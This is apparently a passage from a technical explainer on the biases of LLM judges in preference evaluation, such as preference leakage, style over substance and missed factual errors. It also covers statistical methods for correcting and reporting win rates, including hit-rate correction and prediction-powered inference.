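A judge can also favour a model trained on data that the judge or a related model produced, because the tuned model picks up habits of style that the judge rates highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this effect its name.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then judged comparisons between these "students". The preference leakage score measures how much better the students do under their own teachers. For student i, it takes the win rate WR(i, i) from its own teacher and the win rate WR(i, j) from the other student's teacher, and calculates

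[WR(i, i) − A] / A, where A = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

The score is the average of this value for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, A is 50% and the score is 20%. The score doesn't distinguish between a student's own teacher being too generous and the other teacher being too strict.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the scores were:

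| Teachers and judges | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% |

The results for students based on Qwen-2.5-14B were similar. Li and colleagues describe the effect as widespread, but it was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Both judges may reward the same style, in which case each would favour the other's student as much as its own. This would make them a poor check on each other, even though they come from different companies.

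Leakage was generally greater when the teacher and judge were more closely related. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same companies. Judging with a slightly different model from the same company therefore reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

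The judges' accuracy at recognising their students' answers was mostly around chance, so a judge can favour its student without recognising it. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove features of style, which lowered the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

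### One model as labeller and judge

Many developers now use a language model to label the pairs for preference tuning. If the same model then judges the outputs, the win rate measures how well the policy learned to match that model's preferences. It can rise because the policy improved in ways that people like or because it picked up the model's biases. In AlpacaFarm, using a single GPT-4 prompt for both labelling and judging hid the over-optimisation that appeared in the human results.

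The sentiment test also uses one classifier both to label the training pairs and to score the results, which is legitimate because the classifier's score is the declared goal. An LLM judge is meant to approximate human judgment, so satisfying the judge is not the goal. The main GPT-4 evaluations in the DPO paper did not use one judge in both roles, because people had labelled the training pairs.

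Li and colleagues tested this situation. They first fine-tuned a model on human-written examples and had it write two answers to each prompt. A teacher model, either GPT-4o or Gemini, chose the better answer, and they then trained the model on these choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' own answers. This makes sense because the choices only show which of the model's answers the teacher prefers, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the teacher's text.

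A score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% under the labeller and 47.4% under the other judge. The bias is small, but DPO and PPO were only about four points apart on Reddit summaries. The estimate also comes from one small model and one pair of labellers, and the score varied from 7.7% on one benchmark to 2.7% on the other.

When two methods train on the same labels, some of the leakage cancels out. But the method that fits the labels more closely also learns more of the labeller's quirks, so it may gain an advantage that people wouldn't give it. The comparison is even less fair if one policy learned from GPT labels and the other from human ones.

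The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to the labeller, but companies often don't disclose where their training data came from. Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs. Before any correction, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model 17.8 points more often than the other one. Adding a warning to the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, and asking for reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. An adjustment estimated on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

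Not every study finds such a bias. DeShong and colleagues had five judges score a coaching model for dental hygiene students, and checked whether the judges favoured their own model family or the source of the training data. None met the criterion for bias. Each judge scored answers one at a time instead of choosing between two. The result shows that leakage isn't inevitable, but because no experts graded the answers, it can't rule out a bias that the judges share.

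### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges from different companies, by averaging or majority vote. Suppose one of three judges overstates a policy's win rate by 9 points because it labelled the training pairs, and the other two are unbiased. The average of the three is then 3 points too high. Leaving out the related judge would remove the error, so a panel is most useful when the experimenter doesn't know which judges are related to the policy.

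Using several judges also adds more information than running one judge repeatedly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had several judges score emotional-support conversations with a chatbot on a ten-point scale. Scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge, so averaging many runs of one judge would not have reduced the larger source of disagreement. The ratio may be different for pairwise verdicts.

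Adding judges raises the cost. Three judges that see each pair in both orders need six calls per comparison instead of one, although using small judges can keep the price down. DeShong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge.

Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges does not remove a bias they share. If all three judges overrate a policy by 6 points because its answers are long, their average is also 6 points too high. Random errors may be correlated too. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the error variance by a third compared with one judge, and adding more judges can't reduce it by more than half.

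Huang and colleagues found that agreement within a panel of judges can be much higher than the panel's agreement with people. They report correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 for the individual judge families and about 0.84 for the panel of five. On a separate set of real support conversations, the correlation with human ratings was about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. People rate such conversations inconsistently, so not all of the gap is due to judge error, but the panel's internal agreement can't be used to work out how much is.

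## Do judges recognise wrong answers?

In one dialogue comparison that Rafailov and colleagues published, a user asked "what is 7 plus 2". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an "arithmetic-prefix method" it had made up for memorising numbers. The baseline, the human-preferred response from the dataset, was just "11". GPT-4 chose the baseline, calling it a "direct and accurate answer" and claiming that the DPO response didn't give the correct one.

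Rafailov and colleagues present this as a mistake by GPT-4, but the same explanation appears word for word under another example, about how the United States entered the Second World War. Either GPT-4 wrote the same sentence twice or someone pasted it under the wrong example, so this is weak evidence about GPT-4's arithmetic. In the war example, GPT-4 rightly preferred a baseline answer that named Pearl Harbor to a DPO answer full of invented alliances. But the "accurate" baseline also wrongly placed the attack a month before the country officially entered the war; Congress declared war the day after the attack.

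In a third example, a user wanted help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The baseline asked what the essay should be about, while the DPO model wrote a long paragraph and offered some topics. GPT-4 preferred the DPO response for its detail, even though that response wrongly described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time.

A verdict can depend on an answer's correctness, helpfulness and style. In the arithmetic example, the DPO response had the right sum, but the baseline was better written. In the essay example, the DPO response was arguably more helpful but less accurate. Helpfulness was the only criterion, so how much a false statement should count was left to GPT-4.

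### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and use style to decide only if both answers pass. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question.

Their benchmark tests the second step. They took difficult questions with known answers from existing collections and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. A program checked the answers, and GPT-4o-mini also checked them to catch correct answers that the program rejected for their format. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on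 mathematics and 42 on programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style is similar, and a judge can't do well by recognising the author.

Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, which Tan and colleagues describe as "just slightly better than random guessing". That seems too harsh, because a judge that guessed at random each time would pick the correct answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs. Their 50% baseline applies to a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess when the order is reversed.

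Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% to 80.9%, depending on how much reasoning it did. Models were usually about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6%. In programming, however, Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate than to write, but the programming sample had only 42 pairs.

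### Better at facts, but not at taste?

Judges have improved greatly on this test. In their study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues measured agreement with JudgeBench's correct answers and with the human preferences in MT-Bench:

| Judge | Released | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
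| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o picked the correct answer on 67% of the JudgeBench pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 96%. Each judge's score counts one verdict per pair, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning turned off and might have done better with it on.

Newer judges seem to be much better at checking facts but hardly better at predicting what people like. This fits the link between judging and solving, since newer models can solve more of the problems, but solving a competition problem doesn't help a judge predict which of two travel guides a reader will enjoy.

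But the MT-Bench scores had less room to rise, since two people agree there with a kappa of only about 0.5. Experts can disagree even more. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points to the same Thai bar exam answer, so no judge could have matched them all. The examiner who gave 1 point penalised the candidate for not citing the decisive section of the law, which another examiner considered implicit. Three LLM judges gave the answer 5.5 to 6 points.

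Noise probably doesn't fully explain the judges' low scores. On MT-Bench's first questions, a single person matched the majority 81% of the time with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7. A judge that always predicted the majority could therefore have scored well above 0.5, but none of the 21 judges did.

Ties lower the kappas on MT-Bench (JudgeBench has no ties), but they don't explain the lack of progress. Even when the human chose a winner, GPT-4o picked the same one 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 85% of the time.

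The rise on JudgeBench may be exaggerated. The pairs come from questions on which GPT-4o was inconsistent, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64% to 45%. Still, Llama 3.3 70B had no such disadvantage on the original set and did no better than GPT-4o.

Newer models may also have seen the benchmark in training, because its pairs have been public since 2024. Tan and colleagues suspected the same of RewardBench, an older test where some models scored 97% on the reasoning questions. MT-Bench has been public for longer without a similar rise in scores, but its noisy votes would be harder to learn. Testing the models on new pairs, which the JudgeBench procedure can build from recent questions, would help show whether earlier exposure raised their scores.

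### Style against substance

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can find an error when the two answers are similar in style, so it doesn't show whether the judge would still choose the correct answer if the wrong one were better written.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied this with the Arena-Hard benchmark. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. They then checked how closely each criterion followed the overall score across a set of models, averaging the results for four judges:

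| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges give style more weight than facts or safety. The correlations alone don't prove this, because a judge might form a general impression first and then score style to match. The separate verdict on correctness also comes from the judge, which may have missed errors.

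Their second experiment is more convincing because it altered the responses of their highest-scoring model in several ways. The researchers themselves changed one important fact in each response, for example by saying that a condition never held when the original said it always did. GPT-4o-mini made the stylistic changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone. The wrong facts lowered the model's score by 13%, while shortening the responses lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

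A sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence, while the factual change affected one claim in a long response. Users may also dislike an obnoxious assistant enough to justify a heavy penalty. But reversing an important fact can make an answer useless or dangerous, so a 13% penalty seems far too small.

The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, which had a kappa of only 0.33 on JudgeBench in the study by Norman and colleagues. It may have missed many of the false claims. A judge from 2026 would probably catch more of them, but the JudgeBench results can't show how heavily it would penalise the ones it caught.

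More recent evidence gives some reason for concern. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models attempt the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Human assessors found contradictions and invented legal provisions in Claude 4 Sonnet's answer of over 3,500 words, and warned that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model's grades differed substantially from the assessors' grades. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research showing that judges may favour answers with citations, even fabricated ones. Neither result isolates style as cleanly as the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, which would be inexpensive to repeat with a current judge.

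People can also prefer a polished wrong answer, so agreement with human votes is not a test of correctness. Feuer and colleagues compared how eight leading models scored on several benchmarks. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks with known answers. The human votes correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. These figures are imprecise because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that the Arena-Hard judge's verdicts were even less closely related to correctness than the human votes were.

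Researchers have even made outputs that answer nothing score highly on judge-based benchmarks.

### Giving the judge an answer to compare with

A judge has an easier task if it is given the correct answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) describes a method in which the judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the model's answer is true or false. The judge only has to recognise whether the two answers mean the same thing, which requires much less knowledge than solving the problem.

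Judges given reference answers work very well for short factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared such a judge with a human annotator on 50 answers from each model for each type of question. The judge and the annotator agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several. For questions with several correct answers, the judge received all of them. If it had received only one, it might have rejected the others.

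A wrong reference also misleads the judge. Preference datasets can't be trusted to supply references, because the preferred response is only the better of two and may still be wrong. In the arithmetic example, a judge that used the preferred response as its reference would mark "nine" as wrong every time. Essays and personal advice may have no single correct answer, and the judge may reward similarity to the reference instead of quality. For code, running the program on test cases is safer than comparing it with someone else's solution.

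If there is no reference answer, the judge can write one. The Arena-Hard prompt instructs the judge to answer the question before comparing the two responses. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with this prompt, compared with 50.9% with a plain prompt for a verdict. The score rose most in mathematics, from 66% to 75%, and fell in programming by the equivalent of one pair. The plain prompt also had no instruction to explain the verdict, so some of the improvement may come from the written analysis rather than from the judge's own solution.

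LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports a similar pattern on other questions with checkable answers. Claude 3.5's average accuracy was 68% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge solve the problem first, and 59% with a simpler prompt. The gain was large in mathematics (63% to 86%) but small in programming (52% to 54%). On difficult prompts with human votes, the Arena-Hard prompt raised Claude's agreement with people by only two points, from 65.3% to 67.3%. Solving the problem first helps a judge find the correct answer much more than it helps the judge predict people's preferences.

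A judge that first attempts the problem itself and gets it wrong may then favour whichever response makes the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B usually preferred its own wrong solution to another model's correct one. Asking the judge for an attempt is therefore most useful on problems it can usually solve, and a verified reference answer is better for harder ones.

### When the win rate rises but accuracy does not

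Feuer and colleagues also measured what DPO changed besides the win rate. They started from three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, and trained all three further with DPO. They then compared the models' Arena-Hard win rates with their average scores on benchmarks that have known answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate before and after DPO | World knowledge | Safety |
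|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie model's win rate more than doubled while its score for world knowledge fell by 1.8 points. The other two models also had higher win rates and slightly lower knowledge scores. Scores for following instructions changed by two points or less, which is within the margin of error. The Magpie model's safety clearly improved, as well as its win rate.

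A small loss of knowledge may be acceptable if the assistant becomes safer and more pleasant. The models were also small and trained on one set of preference pairs, and some other tuning methods did better than DPO in the same experiment. The results show that a higher win rate doesn't imply better accuracy, but they don't show that preference tuning always makes a model less accurate.

Suppose two models answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge prefers the tuned model's answer 60% of the time, whether or not the answers are correct. The tuned model wins 60 comparisons, but 18 of those wins come from questions both models got wrong. Its writing may have improved on the other 42. The judge chose the more appealing of two wrong answers on the 18, and a user who finds that answer more convincing may be worse off than before.

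## How can a win rate be corrected and reported properly?

A win rate can be wrong because different prompts, answers or training runs would have produced a different figure (sampling error), or because the judge counted some wins as losses or some losses as wins (judge error). Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but measuring judge error requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

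### Sampling error

If n comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate p is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) on either side of the measured win rate. For a win rate near 50%, that distance is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons, 5 points with 400 and 1 point with 10,000.

With 400 comparisons, an observed win rate of 55% is just distinguishable from a coin flip. But a policy whose true win rate is 55% will score lower than that about half the time, so 400 comparisons are too few to detect its advantage reliably. An 80% chance of detecting it requires around 780 comparisons.

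In the DPO study, people preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval of 52% to 64%. However, most of the roughly 150 pairs were judged twice, so the judgments weren't independent. If the second judgment of a pair added no information, n would be 150 and the interval would be 50% to 66%. The two raters often disagreed, so the second judgment did add some information, which is why the interval given earlier, 51% to 65%, lies between these two.

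The same problem arises when an experimenter samples several answers to each prompt or has the judge see both orders. If verdicts on the same prompt have correlation r, then k verdicts per prompt multiply the variance by 1 + (k − 1)r. If r is 0.3, a thousand verdicts on 100 prompts contain about as much information as 270 verdicts on separate prompts. The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts for each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages.

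### Two policies on the same prompts

Experimenters often compare each of two policies with the same baseline on the same prompts, as Rafailov and colleagues did with the human-written summaries. Some baseline summaries are easy for both policies to beat and others are hard for both, so part of the random variation from the choice of prompts cancels out in the difference between the win rates.

Suppose DPO wins on 61% of 500 prompts and PPO on 57%. Both win on 45% of the prompts, only DPO wins on 16% and only PPO on 12%. The standard error of the 4-point difference is

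√{[0.16 + 0.12 − (0.16 − 0.12)²]/500} = 0.024, or 2.4 points

Treating the win rates as results from two separate sets of prompts gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Neither analysis establishes that DPO is ahead, but a 4-point lead would become statistically significant at about 670 prompts with the paired analysis, compared with 1,160 with the unpaired one.

A bootstrap can also estimate the confidence interval for the difference between two policies' win rates, without a formula. A program draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping both policies' verdicts on each prompt together, then recomputes the difference. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

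### Training runs and repeated verdicts

A win rate measures one trained policy, but papers usually use it to support a claim about a training method. Training again with a different random seed gives a different policy. If the win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one DPO run and one PPO run has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from training alone. A 4-point lead could easily be luck, even with a million prompts. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.3 points.

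Picking the best of several settings adds another error. Suppose five sampling temperatures all have a true win rate of 57%, and the experimenter tests each on a different set of 250 prompts. The best of the five results will be about 3.6 points too high on average. Using the same prompts for all five reduces this error, and retesting the chosen setting on new prompts removes it.

A judge's verdicts also vary between runs. For the closely matched answers in his study, Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to match that of 50 runs with 95% probability. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent but not fully repeatable.

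Running the judge several times on the same pair is worthwhile if the verdict on that pair needs to be right. To estimate a win rate, it is usually better to spend the money on new prompts, because another run on an old prompt reduces only the part of the error that comes from the judge.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let p be the true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's answer. Let s be the judge's hit rate on true wins, and t its hit rate on true losses. The observed win rate w then consists of the true wins that the judge recognises and the true losses that it mistakes for wins:

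w = p · s + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for p gives

p = (w + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly labels 80% of true wins and 70% of true losses, and its labels give a win rate of 55%. The corrected win rate is (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.25/0.5, or 50%, so the policy's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges. The divisor, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

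The judge's errors also multiply the differences between win rates by J, so with the hit rates given above, the measured differences are half as large as they should be. The order can change only if the hit rates differ between the systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its simulations, where a bias cancels in a comparison if it shifts all systems equally but not if it is specific to one system.

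### Whose hit rates?

The DPO study shows how much hit rates can differ. The win rates and agreement rates for GPT-4 with the concise prompt imply these values:

| System compared with PPO | Hit rate on true wins (s) | Hit rate on true losses (t) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Supervised model | 0.63 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 judged both models with the same prompt, on the same task and against the same opponent, but it recognised losses much more reliably for the supervised model than for DPO. This is probably because the supervised model's losses were clearer.

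GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of 54%. With DPO's own hit rates, the formula corrects this to 58%, which necessarily matches the human win rate because the hit rates come from the same judgments. Using the supervised model's hit rates instead gives 84%, so an experimenter with human labels only for the supervised model would have made the estimate far worse by correcting it.

Reusing hit rates saves human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of true wins changes, provided that s and t stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when s and t change. His judges marked single answers to exam questions as right or wrong, but the formula is the same, with p as the share of correct answers.

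On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of hit rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

Checking whether J differs between the systems would have exposed this problem, but finding no significant difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in J, and the two models were practically tied. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

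The safest approach is to collect human labels for every system in the comparison. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let those rates differ between kinds of output.

### How uncertain hit rates widen the interval

Experimenters have to estimate s and t from a limited number of human labels. If there are n judge verdicts, m₁ human-labelled wins and m₀ human-labelled losses, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

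[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − p)² · t(1 − t)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

The first term is the sampling error of the observed win rate, and the other two come from the uncertainty in t and s. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.)

If the observed 55% in the example with s = 0.8 and t = 0.7 comes from 2,000 verdicts, the raw win rate has an interval of 53% to 57%, which looks like a clear win. If the hit rates were estimated from 100 human-labelled wins and 100 human-labelled losses, the corrected interval is about 37% to 63%, which includes 50%.

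The narrow interval is misleading because it estimates the judge's verdicts on more prompts of the same kind, not people's. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true value except at a few win rates, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

But 200 human verdicts on a random sample of the comparisons would give an interval of about 43% to 57% without any judge, so correcting this judge's win rate gives a less precise result than ignoring the judge. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would narrow the corrected interval only to 38% to 62%.

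Lee and colleagues calculated that, at a true win rate of 50%, a judge with equal hit rates on wins and losses must be right about 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels alone. They estimated the hit rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

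When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Arena win rates of six older models, the correction removed most of the bias, bringing the estimates close to the human ones on average. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched methods.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error directly, without separate hit rates for wins and losses. It works as follows:

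1. The judge compares the answers to a large number of prompts.
2. People judge a random sample of comparisons of the same kind, and the judge gives its verdict on those too.
3. The experimenter calculates how much the human win rate differs from the judge's on that sample.
4. The experimenter adds this difference to the judge's win rate on the large set.

With N comparisons that only the judge has seen and n that people have also labelled, the estimate is

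p̂ = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ)

Jᵢ is 1 if the judge counts comparison i as a win and 0 otherwise, and Hⱼ is the human verdict on comparison j, coded the same way. The first sum runs over the N comparisons without human labels, and the second over the n comparisons with human labels.

Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 57% on 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, people give the policy 100 wins and the judge gives it 110. The judge's win rate is 5 points higher than the human one on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 57% − 5% = 52%.

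This is unbiased, but it isn't necessarily more precise than the human labels. If the judge is often wrong in both directions, the 5-point correction is itself very noisy. An improved version, PPI++, therefore chooses a weight λ for the judge:

p̂ = H̄ + λ(J̄_N − J̄_n)

H̄ is the human win rate on the labelled sample, and the two J̄ terms are the judge's win rates on the large set and on the labelled sample. The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to be easier or harder for the policy than the rest. A λ of 0 ignores the judge and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is

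λ = Cov(H, J) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(J)]

Let the judge's 110 wins in the labelled sample include 80 of the 100 true wins, so that its hit rates are again 0.8 and 0.7. The best weight is then 0.46, and the estimate is 50% + 0.46 × (57% − 55%), or about 51%. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 57% | ±2.2 |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
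| Hit-rate correction | 54% | ±12.6 |
| Plain PPI | 52% | ±7.2 |
| PPI++ | 51% | ±6.1 |

The judge's 2,200 verdicts bring the margin down from 6.9 to 6.1 points, as 60 more human labels would have done.

PPI requires the labelled comparisons to be a random sample. If people label only the pairs they find interesting or the ones that were hard for the judge, the average error on that sample is a poor estimate of the average error on the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes such selective labelling as a known way for PPI to fail. The hit-rate correction still works when the labelled sample has an unusual share of true wins, but only if the hit rates are the same there as elsewhere.

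PPI can correct a large judge bias. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a bias of about 13 points on R-Judge, a benchmark about whether AI agents acted safely. PPI methods removed it and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, equivalent to 42% to 56% more labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that put the right model ahead, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

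### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the largest possible saving. With ρ as the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, even an unlimited number of judge verdicts can't make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.25, so adding its verdicts to 200 human labels can give at most the precision of about 270 human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat PPI++ when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and the experimenter labels a random sample without modelling differences between prompts.

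They then show that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker judge marks 85 of the answers correctly. Even if the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, it also rejects 15 right ones, so most of the answers it rejects are correct. In this case ρ² is one third, and each human label is worth at most 1.5 labels used without the judge.

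The theorem requires the judge's agreement rate with the truth to be at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. This assumption is natural for an exam, where a judge that knows less than the model will grade it inaccurately, but it usually doesn't hold for a close comparison between two policies. If DPO's true win rate against PPO is 55%, a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time violates the condition, so the limit of one half doesn't necessarily apply.

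The general bound still applies, and it is often stricter. If people and the judge both split their verdicts evenly, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The judge must then agree with people about 85% of the time before it can halve the number of human labels needed. At 70% agreement, it can reduce that number by only 16%.

This is the same 85% that Lee and colleagues' correction required, and the reason follows from the two variance formulas. With unlimited judge verdicts and a random labelled sample, the hit-rate correction has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of human labels alone. Its variance is lower only if ρ² is above one half, which is also the point above which each human label used with PPI++ is worth more than two used alone.

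In the DPO study's comparison of DPO and PPO, the squared correlation (ρ²) between GPT-4's verdicts and the human labels was only 0.11 with the concise prompt and 0.17 with the simple one. Even unlimited GPT-4 verdicts would have improved precision by at most as much as collecting 12% more human labels with the concise prompt, or 21% more with the simple one. Another person's vote would have predicted a human label even less well, because the raters disagreed so much about individual pairs.

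Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings in expert labels on real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, adding GPT-4's verdicts made each expert label worth at most nearly two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, each label was worth more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised this value, to slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

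A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could get around the limit of one half, making each label worth up to four. Such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the prompts into groups and labelling a sample from each can also help, but Dorner and colleagues rarely got past a factor of two this way for the strongest models.

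The limit applies to methods that make no assumption about the judge's bias. If earlier studies gave good reason to think the bias was small, the raw verdicts could be much more informative. With the concise prompt, GPT-4's error for DPO was 4 points, which equals the standard error of a win rate estimated from about 150 human votes, so a cheap judge known to be that accurate would be very useful. With the simple prompt, the error was 11 points, equal to the standard error from only about 20 votes. Without human labels, an experimenter could not have known which prompt was better.

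### What to report

A win rate is much easier to interpret if the experimenter reports the following:

- **The number of prompts and a confidence interval** that treats each prompt as one unit. This guards against mistaking chance, or repeated verdicts on the same prompts, for a real difference.
- **The paired difference**, if two policies share a baseline. Comparing two separate intervals can hide a real difference.
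- **The number of training runs and settings tried.** A single lucky run, or the best of many settings, can make a method look better than it is.
- **Human verdicts on a random sample for every system compared**, with the judge's hit rates on wins and losses. These expose errors that favour one system.
- **Both the raw and the corrected win rate**, and the method of correction. Otherwise an experimenter could choose whichever figure looks better.
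- **The judge's exact version, the date, the full prompt and the rules for order and ties.** Without these, a change in the judge can pass for a change in the policies.
- **The answers and individual verdicts.** Others can then find mistakes in the calculation, or repeat the comparison after the judge's retirement.

Fiedler adds that experimenters should make a weaker claim when the hit rates are poor, instead of trying other corrections until one gives a favourable result. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose a much longer form with 45 questions. It covers the judge's version and scoring, as well as what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect and what harm a wrong result could do. Those questions matter for a medical summariser, but few researchers will answer all 45 for a routine comparison of two training methods.

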